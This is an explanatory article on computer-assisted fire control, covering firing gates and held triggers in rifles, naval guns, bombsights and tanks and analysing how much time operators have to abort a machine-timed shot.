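# Computer-assisted fire control and who decides when a weapon fires

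## How a fire-control computer aims, and the steps between choosing a target and firing

A fire-control computer uses measurements of a target, a weapon and the air between them to calculate the ballistic solution, the direction in which the weapon must point for the projectile to meet the target. If the target is moving, the weapon must aim ahead of it by a distance gunners call the lead. Navies fitted mechanical fire-control computers to warships early in the twentieth century, once guns could reach further than a gunner could judge by eye. Anti-aircraft batteries, bombers and tanks later adopted them, and electronics have since made them small enough for a rifle.

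Some fire-control computers also time the shot. The operator designates a target, which means marking it for the computer to follow (makers also say "tag" or "lock"), and then holds the trigger down. The weapon fires when its aim matches the ballistic solution closely enough. The operator has therefore agreed to a shot without choosing its exact moment, and the delay before it fires may last from a tenth of a second to several seconds. Whether the operator can still reconsider the target during that delay depends partly on people and rules, but the mechanics set the limits.

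### The steps that a trigger pull joins

Pulling the trigger of an ordinary rifle both commits the person to shooting and sets the moment of the shot. Armies teach the trigger pull as part of a longer sequence. *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, a notice on the trade site Soldier Systems, describes an Army circular that sets out one engagement process for all direct-fire weapons, from the rifle to the tank gun. The training article *How Will You Take the Shot?* lists the steps as detect, identify, decide, engage and assess.

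Detecting a target means noticing that something is there, while identifying it means establishing what it is and whose side it is on. In a tank crew, identification is visibly separate from firing because different people give the command and fire. Under the US Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery*, the tank commander must positively identify the threat before giving the command that lets the crew fire, as a precaution against shooting at their own side. A rifleman does not have to wait for anyone else. The US Army's field manual for small infantry units, *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, assumes that a soldier who fires does so "with the intent to kill or destroy an enemy target". On that account, the soldier makes the decision by pulling the trigger, although under the manual platoon and squad leaders are also legally and morally responsible for the effects of their subordinates' fire.

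"Engage" is a single step in the Army's list, and a fire-control computer can split it. It helps to count six acts:

- detecting an object;
- identifying it;
- designating it, so that the computer follows that object and no other;
- deciding to fire;
- timing the shot;
- aborting, which covers any act that withdraws consent before the shot, such as releasing the trigger or clearing the designation.

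An operator may designate an object, which means pointing to it, to get its range or to have the computer follow it while he works out what it is. Neither use involves a decision to fire, and the computer can follow an object whether or not anyone has identified it correctly. The operator can also point inaccurately. In *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, a survey for the US Army Research Laboratory of why bullets miss, Luke Strohm (2013) notes that a laser rangefinder performs poorly when the user does not place it properly on the target, because some of the beam then hits other things.

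The Army's five steps do not include aborting. An ordinary trigger hardly requires such a step, because an operator who has not yet pulled it can abort by not pulling it. With a held trigger, however, the weapon will fire unless the operator acts in time to stop it.

### Who does which step

In the oldest and most common arrangement, the computer shows an aiming point and the person fires. *Sniper Weapon Fire Control Error Budget Analysis* (Von Wahlde and Metz, 1999) compared three levels of help for a two-person sniper team. At the lowest level, the team had a standard rifle, a spotting scope and a laser rangefinder, and worked out its own corrections. The middle level added a laser that measured crosswind and a better rangefinder. At the highest level, a computer calculated the full ballistic solution and showed the shooter a corrected aiming point in real time. Even at that level, the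 computer took over only the calculations. The sniper still detected and identified the target, decided whether and when to fire, and could change that decision at any moment before pulling the trigger.

When the shooter holds the trigger back, the computer can also time the shot. *White Feather* (Von Wahlde, 2008) recounts the history of Project White Feather, a 1990s research programme that US Special Operations Command sponsored to extend the range of its snipers. The shooter placed a mark over the target in the sight picture, and motion sensors kept the mark fixed in the scene as the rifle moved. The computer displayed a second mark, the aiming point corrected for range and wind, and the shooter moved the rifle to bring the two marks together. The computer predicted when they would meet and started the firing sequence early enough for the bullet to leave the muzzle at that moment, provided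 that the shooter had enabled the firing circuit by pulling back on the trigger. The programme never fielded the rifle, but according to Mobility Engineering's *Army Researchers Inspire Commercial Rifle Fire Control Systems*, a Texas company later developed a commercial system from the idea.

Many of the snipers who saw the system disliked it. Von Wahlde writes that they seemed reluctant to hand over the timing "despite the fact that they were still the ones pulling the trigger". They were giving up the last act before the shot, which on their own rifles was the trigger pull. With this system, the computer timed the shot after the pull. Von Wahlde is right in one sense to emphasize the pull, since no shot could happen without it.

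He also records that a shooter could line up the marks and fire for himself instead of leaving the timing to the machine. But the corrected aiming point moved whenever the measured wind changed, and field experiments showed that people found it hard to line up two marks when one kept moving. The case for machine timing therefore rested on the limits of human hands and reaction times, and did not require a claim that a computer judged targets better.

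In the remaining arrangement, the computer also selects the target. The operator sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a kind of object, and the system selects whatever its sensors and software match to them. Because no person designates the target, an operator who wants to reconsider has to find out what the system has selected and object before the weapon fires.

US policy distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the target. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This definition covers both a rifle with a held trigger and a rifle whose sight only displays an aiming point, because a person selects the target in both cases. The two rifles differ in how the shot is timed, but timing is not part of the definition.

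### From range to aiming point

The calculation begins with range, because range largely determines how long the projectile is in the air, and most corrections grow with that time. A laser rangefinder measures range by timing a pulse to the target and back. Without one, a shooter can estimate range by comparing the target's apparent size in the sight with its assumed real size, but any error in the assumed size produces a proportional error in the range.

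Time of flight also depends on how fast the bullet leaves the muzzle and how quickly the air slows it. A small-arms computer usually relies on a stored muzzle velocity for the type of ammunition the user selects, which it may adjust for temperature, rather than measuring each shot. Strohm explains that the true velocity varies with the temperature of the rounds and with small differences in the mass of propellant. To calculate drag, the computer needs the density of the air, which it derives from the temperature and pressure that sensors measure or the user enters. Thinner air slows the bullet less, so the shot lands higher.

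Gravity pulls the bullet down in flight, so the barrel must point above the line of sight to offset the drop. If the shooter lets the weapon lean to one side, part of that upward correction becomes a sideways one. At 300 m, where a typical rifle bullet drops about 0.7 m, a five-degree lean moves the impact about 6 cm sideways. A tilt sensor can measure the lean, but the White Feather engineers left it out because they assumed a sniper's rifle would hardly roll. Every such system also depends on the sight and barrel staying aligned as they were when someone last checked them by firing at a known distance, and rough handling can shift them without any visible sign.

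To calculate the lead, the computer must also measure the target's motion across the line of sight, which it does by briefly tracking the designated object. If a drone crosses at 15 m/s at a range of 100 m, and a bullet averages 860 m/s over that distance, the bullet takes 100 ÷ 860, or about 0.116 s, to reach that range. In that time the drone travels 15 × 0.116, or about 1.7 m, so the weapon must aim that far in front of it.

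If the drone is a disc 30 cm across, a ten per cent error in its measured speed is enough to cause a miss, because it shifts the 1.7 m lead by 17 cm and the drone's edge is only 15 cm from its centre. The calculation also assumes that the drone will keep its speed and heading while the bullet is in the air, which no measurement taken before the shot can confirm.

A single bullet is the easiest way to see how the corrections grow with distance. *Effect of Crosswind on Direct-Fire Projectile Dispersion and Hit Probability* (Weinacht and Oberlin, 2018), another Army Research Laboratory study, uses a generic rifle bullet that leaves the muzzle at 900 m/s. Its figures for the bullet's speed and drag give the following values. The lead is again for a target crossing at 15 m/s.

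| Range | Time of flight | Drop | Drift in a 1 m/s crosswind | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.12 s | 7 cm | under 1 cm | 1.8 m |
| 300 m | 0.40 s | 0.7 m | 7 cm | 6 m |
| 600 m | 1.0 s | 3.8 m | 33 cm | 15 m |

Against a fast target at short range, nearly all of the difficulty is in calculating the lead, and wind hardly matters. A stationary target at long range needs no lead. The projectile drops a lot over that distance, but the drop is predictable once the range is known accurately, so the remaining difficulty is wind.

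### Why crosswind is hard to measure

For a crosswind that is the same all along the path, the sideways drift *Z* follows from a short formula:

*Z* = *W* (*t* − *R* / *V*₀)

Here *W* is the crosswind speed, *t* the time of flight, *R* the range and *V*₀ the muzzle velocity. The fraction *R* / *V*₀ is the time the bullet would take without air resistance, so the bracket is the delay caused by drag. At 600 m the generic bullet takes 1.0 s, instead of 0.67 s without drag. Multiplying the 0.33 s difference by a crosswind of 1 m/s gives the 33 cm in the table.

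Wind is seldom the same all along a projectile's path, because hills, trees and turbulence change it from place to place, and it also shifts from second to second. Kaviratna, Costello and Slegers (2013), in *Projectile Fire-Control Algorithm in a Spatially Varying Wind Field*, observed that fire-control solutions nevertheless typically assume a constant crosswind. This can work because, whatever the pattern of wind along the path, some constant wind would cause the same total drift. The computer needs only that equivalent value, but it is difficult to find. A small wind gauge beside the shooter measures the wind only at that spot. As Von Wahlde points out, infinitely many wind patterns lead to the same deflection, and a reading at any single place may be far from the equivalent value.

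Wind near the muzzle deflects a bullet more than wind near the target, because the sideways speed the bullet gains early in flight keeps carrying it off course the rest of the way. Weinacht and Oberlin split a 600 m path into quarters and found that wind in the last quarter contributed only 11% of the drift that a uniform wind would cause. The nearer air is also easier to observe, but much of the drift still depends on wind farther downrange.

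White Feather's engineers tried measuring the wind with lasers. One type of sensor tracks drifting patches of dust and vapour, and has to sweep its beam across an area. Another measures the speed of airborne particles from the change in frequency of the returning light. It sends beams to either side of the line of fire, and its calculation fails if the wind differs between them. A third type uses the shimmer of the air, much as an experienced shot uses heat haze, and gives one weighted value for the whole path. It cannot measure the wind when the air hardly shimmers. One prototype of this kind matched the wind gauges well on a bright day, then failed completely in front of snipers on a cloudy one. Its laser was too weak, and the engineers had not realised that it had been relying on sunlight.

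Weinacht and Oberlin wrote in 2018 that arguably no system sensed the whole wind field from muzzle to target within the size, weight, power and cost that a rifle allows. Their simulation also cast doubt on how much a perfect system would help. In it, an expert firing at a man-sized silhouette at 600 m hit 10% of the time with no wind correction. He hit 20% of the time with the simplest estimating rule from the Army's manuals, which sorts the wind into full, half or no value by its direction. With complete knowledge of the wind he still hit only 36% of the time, because errors of aim, range and ammunition remained. A less steady shooter gained much less. Von Wahlde reports an earlier field experiment with many sniper teams, in which corrections from wind instruments did no better than the teams' own estimates. He attributes this to the instruments, which, like the teams, could only estimate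 the wind along a particular bullet's path.

So a person often estimates the crosswind and enters it by hand. When the computer receives live wind readings instead, the aiming point moves as the wind changes, which pushes designers towards letting the machine time the shot. In September 1995 the White Feather team compared an engineer with little shooting experience, who sat and used the prototype, with a skilled Army sniper, who lay prone and used a standard rifle. Each fired ten shots at 800 m in a wind that kept switching sides. The sniper's shots landed close together but to the right of the target, and only one hit. Nine of the engineer's ten were within the target's width. The corrected aiming point on the engineer's display had kept moving from one side of the target to the other, and Von Wahlde thinks a person would have struggled to pull the trigger at the right instant. He may well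 be right, but the trial is weak evidence for this because the engineer's computer had readings from six wind gauges and the sniper had none. The result therefore does not separate the value of machine timing from the value of the wind data.

### The firing gate

Strohm divides the causes of a miss into biases, which stay the same for every shot on a given occasion, and random errors, which change from shot to shot. A shooter or a computer can estimate a bias and correct for it. Random errors are by definition unpredictable, so he concludes that the shooter cannot compensate for them. The shooter's unsteady aim is among the largest random errors.

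A firing gate gets around this difficulty by blocking the shot until the aiming error, the angle between the weapon's actual direction and the direction given by the ballistic solution, is within a set limit. The weapon still wanders at random, but the gate does not need to predict its movement.

A small model shows what this gains and what it costs. The angles are in milliradians (mrad), and one milliradian covers 10 cm at a distance of 100 m. Suppose that the weapon's direction scatters around the correct one in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation *σ* vertically and horizontally. The chance that the aiming error at a given moment is smaller than some angle *r* is then

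*P* = 1 − exp(−*r*² / 2*σ*²)

Within one, two and three standard deviations this gives 39%, 86% and 99%, the same percentages that Strohm quotes for shots on a target.

If *σ* is 2 mrad and the target is a disc of 1.5 mrad radius, the size of the 30 cm drone at 100 m, a person who fires at a random moment hits with a probability of 1 − exp(−2.25/8), or about 24%. With a gate of 0.5 mrad radius, the weapon points within the gate for 1 − exp(−0.25/8) of the time, or about 3%. If the computer makes an independent check of the aim every 0.1 s, it needs 32.5 checks on average before it fires, a mean wait of about 3.3 s. Every shot it releases then hits, because the gate lies wholly inside the target.

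The wait averages 3.3 s, but it varies so much that the operator cannot count on having time to reconsider. Half of the shots come within 2.3 s, a tenth take longer than 7 s, and in about 3% of cases the gate is open at the first check. The chance that the weapon fires at the next check stays at 3% however long the operator has been holding the trigger, so the time already spent waiting cannot be used to predict how much is left. If the operator sees that the target is the wrong one and needs, say, half a second to let go, the weapon will fire first about 14% of the time.

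That result also depends on an unsteady hold. Weinacht and Oberlin take an aiming error of 0.4 mil for an expert and 1.2 mil for a soldier of middling qualification, and a mil is within 2% of a milliradian. Putting those values into the same model, with the same target and the same gate, changes the picture:

| Aiming error per axis | Hits without a gate | Gate open | Mean wait | Weapon fires within half a second |
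|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mrad | over 99% | 54% | 0.2 s | 98% |
| 1.2 mrad | 54% | 8% | 1.2 s | 35% |
| 2.0 mrad | 24% | 3% | 3.3 s | 14% |

Against a target of this size, the gate gives the expert almost no benefit and almost no time to abort after pressing the trigger, while an unsteady shooter benefits a great deal and has a few seconds on average to abort. A tripod, a stabilised mount or more practice moves a shooter up the table. Improving the system's ordinary performance therefore also shortens the time the operator has to withdraw consent, unless the designers deliberately add a delay.

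The model leaves out a good deal, starting with the scatter of the ammunition. Rounds differ slightly, so even a perfectly aimed rifle spreads its shots. This scatter is the reason to use a gate as narrow as 0.5 mrad. Under the model's assumptions, a gate as wide as the target would also produce only hits, after a mean wait of just 0.4 s. But with a scatter of 0.3 mrad per axis, close to Weinacht and Oberlin's figure for current rifles and carbines, roughly 15% of shots from the wide gate would miss, because the weapon often fires while pointing near the target's edge. With the narrow gate, fewer than one in a thousand would miss. The longer wait provides a margin against errors that arise after the computer has released the shot.

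Delay uses up some of the same margin, because the weapon keeps moving during the short time between the computer's signal and the bullet leaving the barrel. If the weapon drifts off the solution at 10 mrad per second, a delay of 0.05 s adds 0.5 mrad of error, which equals the radius of the gate. White Feather's computer compensated for the delay by predicting when the two marks would cross, which works as long as the shooter's movement stays smooth.

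The target may also turn while the bullet is in flight. If a drone starts to accelerate sideways at 1 g just as the bullet leaves, it will be about 7 cm from its predicted position after 0.12 s, still within the 15 cm radius. Over the one-second flight to 600 m, the same manoeuvre carries it almost 5 m. The gate cannot prevent this error because it arises after the gate opens.

The assumption of independent checks is probably the least realistic. A human hand sways smoothly, so the aim at one check resembles the aim a tenth of a second earlier. Openings would therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them, and the real mean wait could differ considerably from 3.3 s. Shooters also steer towards the aiming point instead of drifting at random, which should shorten the wait. The figures in the table indicate only the rough scale.

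The most important omission for the decision to fire is that the gate checks the weapon's direction against the ballistic solution without checking the solution itself. The sniper of 1995 shot a tight group in the wrong place because he misjudged the wind, and a gate using the same estimate would have allowed every one of those shots. The gate does not check the target's identity either. If the operator has designated the wrong object, the aiming error is just as small, so the gate opens just as readily.

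## Design records from ships, aircraft and tanks: machine-timed firing before the computerised rifle

A ship's guns roll with its deck, so a barrel that points correctly at one moment points too high or too low a second later. If the machinery is fast enough, the crew can drive the guns against the roll and keep them on the target. Otherwise they can leave each gun at a fixed angle to the deck and fire as the roll carries it through the right direction. Accuracy then depends on the moment of firing, and by the 1890s inventors were proposing machines to time the shot.

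### Firing on the roll

Percy Scott, a British naval officer who reformed the fleet's gunnery, designed a director, a central sight from which one crew could aim and fire all of a ship's main guns. A prototype went into the battleship *Africa* in 1907. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, a battleship's main guns could not elevate fast enough to follow the roll. The man at the sight, called the director layer, therefore set his crosshairs so that the target would pass through them at a chosen point in the roll. He pressed the firing key when it did, and could change his mind until then.

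The weakness of this method was the layer's reaction time. If a ship rolls five degrees to either side over a 14-second cycle, its deck turns at 2π × 5 / 14, or about 2.2 degrees per second, as it passes through level. A layer who presses the key a tenth of a second late fires with the guns 0.22 degrees (nearly 4 mrad) off, almost eight times the radius of the 0.5 mrad firing gate in the rifle example.

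Ludwig Obry had already patented a machine to time the firing of a ship's guns. In *Gyroscopic controlled firing mechanism for ships guns*, Obry (1897) described a gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps its direction as the ship moves, connected to contacts in the firing circuit. When the deck came level, the contacts met and the guns fired. One set of contacts responded to roll and served the broadside guns, another responded to pitch and served the bow and stern guns, and the turret guns could use both together. Obry added that it might be better to ignite the charge a fraction of a second before the deck came level, because gunpowder burns slowly.

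Obry's patent records what he intended and is no evidence that any ship carried the device. He wrote that earlier apparatus had used a pendulum to make the contact, which he thought inadequate because a pendulum itself swings about. Machine timing is therefore older than his first patent, which Austria granted in 1895.

The Royal Navy adopted a gyroscopic system during the First World War. In November 1915, James Henderson, a professor of applied mechanics at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, applied for an English patent on a sight that kept the ship's roll from moving the gunlayer's view. The American version of the patent, *Sighting Device* (Henderson, 1925), describes a telescope in which a gyroscope held the prisms steady while the ship moved, so that the target's image stayed still on the crosshairs. In a variant for periscopes, the gyroscope turned a mirror through half the angle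 of the roll, because turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected ray by two.

By the usual account, the Henderson firing gear connected a stabilised sight to the firing circuit. The gunlayer kept the sight on the target and the trigger pressed, and the gear closed the circuit when the ship's roll brought the guns to the right angle. That would make it an early example of a held trigger, and releasing the trigger before the circuit closed should have prevented the shot. The patent covers the sight but not the firing circuit, so it cannot confirm either point.

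### The stable vertical

The design record is much fuller for the American equivalent. US battleships and cruisers carried an instrument called a stable vertical, and *Surface Fire Control Problem*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook, explains how it works. A wheel spinning at about 8,500 revolutions per minute keeps its axis upright, and a pair of connected mercury tanks pushes it back if it strays. Motors follow the wheel and so measure how far the deck has tilted across the line of sight and along it, the second of which the Navy called "level". Older directors took these angles from telescopes that men held on the horizon, so human error affected the result, and the method failed when nobody could see the horizon.

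The next chapter of Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, *Main Battery Systems*, describes how the instrument was used in heavy cruisers with nine 8-inch guns that had a range of about 30,000 yards (27 km). The instrument had two main ways of firing the guns, and only one of them held the shot until a set condition was met.

In normal seas the ship used continuous aim. Power drives moved the guns to counter the roll, so they held their direction in space and the crew could fire at any point in the roll. A selector switch took the automatic contacts out of the circuit, and a person fired by closing a hand key.

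In seas too rough for the guns to stay on target, the crew switched to selected level. The operator set a fixed tilt on the instrument, usually near the middle of the roll, and the guns stopped correcting for the roll. When the battery was ready, he closed a separate automatic firing key. The guns fired only when the deck reached the set tilt and one contact swept past another, completing the circuit. A compensator advanced the moment slightly to allow for the time the shell took to leave the barrel, as Obry had suggested and as the White Feather computer later did for a rifle. A setting near the middle is practical because every roll passes through it, whereas a small roll may never reach a tilt near the extreme. But the deck also turns fastest in the middle, which makes the moment hardest to catch by hand.

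If the automatic mechanism failed, the operator could still fire on the roll by watching two index marks on the instrument and closing the hand key when they lined up. A White Feather shooter could do much the same with the marks in his sight.

The crew could wire the automatic contacts in series with the firing keys at the stable vertical or in the director high on the ship. The wiring suggests that opening a key before the contacts met would have stopped the salvo, because current in a series circuit flows only when every switch is closed. But Naval Ordnance and Gunnery presents the keys as a means of firing. The closest thing to a final check it mentions is a signal key, which the operator used to warn the ship that a salvo was coming.

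In the ship with a 14-second roll, the deck passes through level every seven seconds, so an operator who closes the automatic key at a random moment waits 3.5 seconds on average and never more than seven. That average is close to the unsteady rifle shooter's, but the ship's operator had a better chance to abort because he could predict the shot from dials showing the present tilt and the selected one. Real seas are less regular, but the dials would still have shown him most of what he needed.

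The man at the stable vertical's firing key may not have known enough about the target to want to stop. He worked in the plotting room, below the waterline and inside the armour, and could not see the enemy ship. Lookouts and search-radar operators reported targets, and a crew of eight in the director followed the chosen one by telescope or radar. The plotting room received the results as dial readings, signal lights, radar echoes and telephone messages. If somebody in the director realised that the target was the wrong ship, he could withhold fire himself only if the firing circuit ran through his own key. Otherwise he had to tell the plotting room before the next roll.

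Radar showed where something was but gave limited help in identifying it. The cruiser's main gunnery radar had a beam about one degree wide, which covers about 350 yards at a range of 20,000 yards. Two ships at that range and less than 350 yards apart would usually appear as a single wide echo if they were equally distant from the cruiser, although a skilled operator could sometimes separate them.

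The system could keep aiming at a ship hidden by smoke or darkness. Its computer, the rangekeeper, combined measured range and bearing with an estimate of the target's course and speed, which its operator corrected whenever predictions differed from observations. If the crew lost sight of the target, they could use the predicted bearing in place of the observed one. The firing circuit would still work as before, because the stable vertical compared one angle of the deck with another and used no information about what the target was.

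Automatic and hand-operated contacts coexisted, and *Fire control apparatus*, a US patent, mentions directors of both kinds. The cruisers used machine timing in bad weather, and the operating instructions for another American system, *FCS Mark37*, list "Selected Firing" among the alternate methods. American designers seem to have let the machine control when the gun fired if they could not hold it on the target, and to have returned that decision to a person if they could.

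### Bombsights and release buttons

An aircraft dropping an unguided bomb has only one correct moment to release it on each pass. The Norden bombsight, which American heavy bombers carried in the Second World War, was built to find that moment. The bombardier entered the aircraft's height and the type of bomb, pointed a small telescope at the target and adjusted two controls until the crosshairs stayed on it without further adjustment. The sight used the telescope's turning speed to work out the aircraft's speed over the ground, and from that it calculated the dropping angle, which is the angle between the vertical and the line to the target at the moment of release. It also steered the aircraft through the autopilot. The telescope tilted towards the vertical as the bomber approached, and when it reached the dropping angle, an electrical contact closed and released the bombs.

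A rough calculation shows why designers wanted a machine to time the release. Without air resistance, a bomb dropped from 6,100 m (20,000 feet) takes about 35 seconds to reach the ground. At a ground speed of 100 m/s it travels 3.5 km forward in that time, so it must leave the aircraft when the target is still 30 degrees ahead of the vertical. Each tenth of a second of delay moves the point of impact 10 m.

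The bombardier gave his consent early, by choosing the target, setting up the sight and switching on the bomb-release controls. After that, he did not have to keep anything pressed. The telescope would keep turning and the bombs would drop unless he intervened, for example by switching the release controls off. A held trigger works the opposite way, because the attack ends if the operator does nothing, is wounded or loses his grip.

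Later strike aircraft again required the pilot to hold down a control until the weapon released. In continuously computed release point mode, the pilot designates a target with a cursor on the head-up display, the radar or a camera. The computer shows him where to steer and how long remains until release. He holds down the weapon-release button, and the computer releases the bomb when its predicted impact point matches the designated position. If he lets go before then, the bomb stays on the aircraft.

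The same aircraft usually also have a mode without the gate, called the continuously computed impact point, in which a mark on the head-up display shows where a bomb would land if released now. The pilot flies the mark onto the target and presses the button when they meet, so he has to be looking at the target, or at least at the ground where it should be, at release. In the release-point mode, he may have designated a radar echo or coordinates several kilometres away. That mode gives him a countdown and an easy way to abort, but he may see nothing during the countdown that would give him a reason to abort.

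### Tank guns that follow a sight

A tank gun pitches over rough ground faster and less regularly than a ship rolls. American Sherman tanks of the Second World War had a gyroscopic stabiliser that steadied the gun in elevation, with the gunner's sight linked to the gun. When the gun strayed, the crosshairs moved with it, so the gunner could see the error and decide when to fire. The design therefore did not need a gate.

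Many later tanks reversed this arrangement. The gunner steers a light, stabilised sight, and the heavy gun follows it, with the computer adding corrections for range and lead. He gets a much steadier picture, but it no longer shows where the gun is pointing. The crosshairs may rest on the target while the gun is still catching up after a bump. Several designs, including the German Leopard 2, therefore have a firing gate that compares the direction of the gun with that of the sight. In a design that requires the gunner to keep the trigger pressed, he can stop the shot by letting go before the gate opens.

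The gunner would rarely have time to reconsider after pulling the trigger. Modern gun drives follow the sight closely, so the gate normally delays the shot by only a fraction of a second, as it did for the expert in the rifle model. If he is going to change his mind, he has to do so before he touches the trigger, while the commander is still identifying the threat.

### ATLAS

In all of these systems, people found and chose the target before the machine began its work. The US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) project moved the machine's work to the start of this sequence. In February 2019, the Army published a notice asking companies and universities for ideas on automatic target recognition and fire control for ground combat vehicles. It wanted vehicles to acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could with existing manual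 methods.

Journalists took this as a plan for tanks that would choose and attack targets by themselves, and opponents of autonomous weapons objected. Within weeks, the Army revised the notice, adding that the project remained subject to the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons and that nothing in the notice changed the department's policy. Officials also said that a soldier would still decide whether to fire.

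Much of the quarrel came from the word "engage", which the Army's list treats as a single step. A system that finds a vehicle, labels it, turns the gun toward it and then waits for the gunner has done part of the engaging, and so has one that fires. The original notice did not distinguish between the two, so the critics' reading was fair. The revision settled which rules applied but did not specify what the gunner would see, how long he would have, or whether he would press a trigger once or hold it.

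Those details matter more for ATLAS than they did for the stable vertical. A gunner who finds a target himself looks at it for some seconds before he fires. If the computer presents a target with the gun already aimed, he may have almost no time between first seeing the target and his last chance to reconsider. The threefold gain in speed could come from the time in which he would have noticed a mistake.

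### From the manual to the crew

Manuals and patents are good evidence of what a switch was meant to do but poor evidence of how people used it. American bombers often flew in formations in which only the leading aircraft, and perhaps a deputy, aimed with the Norden bombsight. The other crews released their bombs by hand when they saw the leader's fall, so the machine did not directly time most of the drops, although its design suggests that it did.

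The cruiser textbook has the same limit. It describes firing by hand key, by automatic contacts and, if the electricity failed, by percussion. It cannot show how often crews used each method in battle, or whether anyone ever opened a key in the seconds before the contacts met.

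## Rifles that hold the shot until the aim is good

In 2013 a Texas company called TrackingPoint began selling a hunting rifle with a firing gate, built into its sight and trigger, that holds the shot until the aim is good. According to Buol's *TrackingPoint*, the founder, John McHale, got the idea on a hunt in Tanzania, where he missed a gazelle several times at about 300 yards because he could not stay steady while pressing the trigger. The Israeli company Smart Shooter sells armies a sight called SMASH, which fits on an existing rifle and times the shot in a similar way.

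Both products combine a firing gate with a held trigger, but the evidence about them is uneven. TrackingPoint's customer manuals cover errors as well as normal use, while Smart Shooter's brochure and public statements mostly describe the sight working as intended. Smart Shooter's patents cover more, but the company may not have built everything in them.

### TrackingPoint: tag, track and hold

The shooter of an early TrackingPoint rifle used a red button in front of the trigger guard to place a coloured dot on the part of the animal he wanted to hit. Snow describes the next steps in *TrackingPoint Field Test*, based on a hunt in Texas with the company's staff. A blue cross in the display marked the aim after the computer had corrected for range, air conditions and the wind, which Snow entered by hand. Squeezing the trigger armed the rifle and turned the cross red, but the rifle fired only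 when he brought the cross onto the dot. Buol adds that the computer updated the ballistic solution 54 times a second, and that the shooter still had to be holding the trigger when the cross met the dot.

After tagging the target, the shooter could therefore withhold the shot by releasing the trigger or by keeping the cross away from the dot. The correction for drop had moved the cross off the target, and only the shooter could bring it back. So if he stopped steering because something looked wrong, the rifle usually would not fire, although an unsteady hand might still carry the cross over the dot.

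Kirsten Joy Weiss, a former national shooting champion, tried the rifle in 2014 and wrote about it for The Truth About Guns. She found the delay awkward because she was used to squeezing the trigger fully only when the sight was exactly where she wanted it, whereas this rifle made her squeeze first and then fired "when it's ready". If she took too long to bring the marks together, or moved too far from the target, the rifle dropped the tag and she had to start again. She found this a nuisance, but it also meant that old tags expired.

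Accounts of the tag button differ. Buol describes holding it down to tag and pressing it again to remove the tag. In a preview by the gun magazine Recoil, the first press measures the range and the second places the tag. The two accounts may describe different software versions, but a shooter trying to clear a tag in a hurry would need to know which procedure applied.

Later models moved the tagging to the trigger. TrackingPoint's *Owner's Manual M1400 EMR* presents this as a faster way to engage a target. When the shooter squeezes the trigger partway, the sight measures the range, steadies the picture and shows where the tag will go. A full squeeze places the tag, starts the tracking and arms the rifle. The shooter therefore chooses the target and consents to the shot in one continuous movement. On the early rifle, a hunter could tag an animal and study it with his finger off the trigger.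 The later precision modes don't allow this pause, because the rifle is armed whenever the sight is tracking a target. The manual warns against squeezing quickly, which can place a tag by accident.

TrackingPoint's *Owner's Manual M300*, for a smaller semi-automatic model, states that in the precision modes the tag clears when the shooter releases the trigger. Letting go therefore withdraws both the designation of the target and the consent to fire. The exception is Auto-Acquire mode, in which the rifle stores the tagged spot and tags it again at the next pull unless the shooter clears it with a separate button. Letting go in this mode still stops the shot, but a shooter who squeezes again without clearing the tag may be resuming the attack he has just abandoned.

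The M1400 also has a setting for how far the aiming mark moves away from the tag after the shooter places the tag. The manual does not explain the setting's purpose, but one effect is that the shooter must deliberately move the aim back to the target even at short range, where the correction for drop alone would be too small to separate the mark from the tag.

TrackingPoint says in both manuals that the rifle cannot fire by itself, because all the force needed to release the shot comes from the shooter's finger. Buol writes that a solenoid, an electrically driven plunger, releases the shot. The company's account seems more likely, because its patent documents support it. *Trigger Assembly and System Including a Blocking Mechanism* (Bailey, Lupher and Reimers, 2013) describes a trigger that releases the firing mechanism, and the later patent of the same title specifies that the user's force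 does this unless a block prevents it. White Feather had used a different arrangement. In a letter that the U.S. Army quotes, Von Wahlde told TrackingPoint that his team had replaced the trigger with a switch that armed the system, and he called the company's solution "elegant".

If the shooter's finger supplies the force that fires the rifle, the rifle cannot fire after the shooter lets go of the trigger, whatever the computer has calculated. If the trigger is a switch and a motor fires the rifle, the firing circuit must keep checking the switch until the last moment to provide the same protection.

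How long the hunter waits depends partly on a setting that TrackingPoint calls the kill zone, which is how close the aim must be to the tag before the rifle may fire. It runs from 0.1 to 4.0 minutes of angle, where one minute is a sixtieth of a degree, or about 0.29 mrad. The company recommends 0.2 for stationary targets and 0.5 for moving ones. If these figures are radii, the simple model of independent checks roughly estimates that an expert whose aim scatters by 0.4 mrad would be within the zone about 1% of the time at the 0.2 setting and over 98% of the time at 4.0. A hunter who widens the zone to make the rifle easier to fire therefore loses most of the time he would have had to change his mind.

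Even after the aiming mark enters the zone, the rifle may keep the trigger blocked until the mark reaches its closest point to the tag. This improves accuracy but makes it harder for the shooter to anticipate exactly when the rifle will fire.

### When the tag goes astray

Both TrackingPoint manuals warn that the tracker can lose a target that moves behind brush, turns, or leaves the field of view. The display then briefly shows "Tracking Lost". If the tag has only moved outside the picture, an arrow points towards it. The M300 manual does not specify what happens if tracking fails while the shooter is holding the trigger fully back. The trigger unblocks only when the aiming mark meets a tag, so a buyer has to infer that it stays blocked when the tag is lost.

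In a herd, the tag may jump to another animal, and according to the manuals, the shooter should then reset it. The computer doesn't alert him, presumably because it treats the new animal as the old one. He has to notice the jump himself and release the trigger before the aiming mark meets the tag. He has a reasonable chance if the second animal is some distance away, because he must swing the rifle to reach the tag. If the animals overlap, the jump may bring the tag closer to the aiming mark and leave him less time to notice.

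The M300 manual's only guidance on people who walk into the line of fire is the general rule that a shooter must be sure of the target and what lies beyond it. A person who completely hid the animal might interrupt the tracking and block the shot, but only as a side effect. A person walking behind the animal would not interrupt the tracking in this way.

The rifle can send its picture to a phone or tablet so that a second person can help. Snow thought this invaluable for a guide checking that the client had chosen the right animal. The manuals describe the link as a way to watch and advise, with no button for the guide to stop a shot. To stop one, the guide has to speak, and the shooter has to understand and let go of the trigger.

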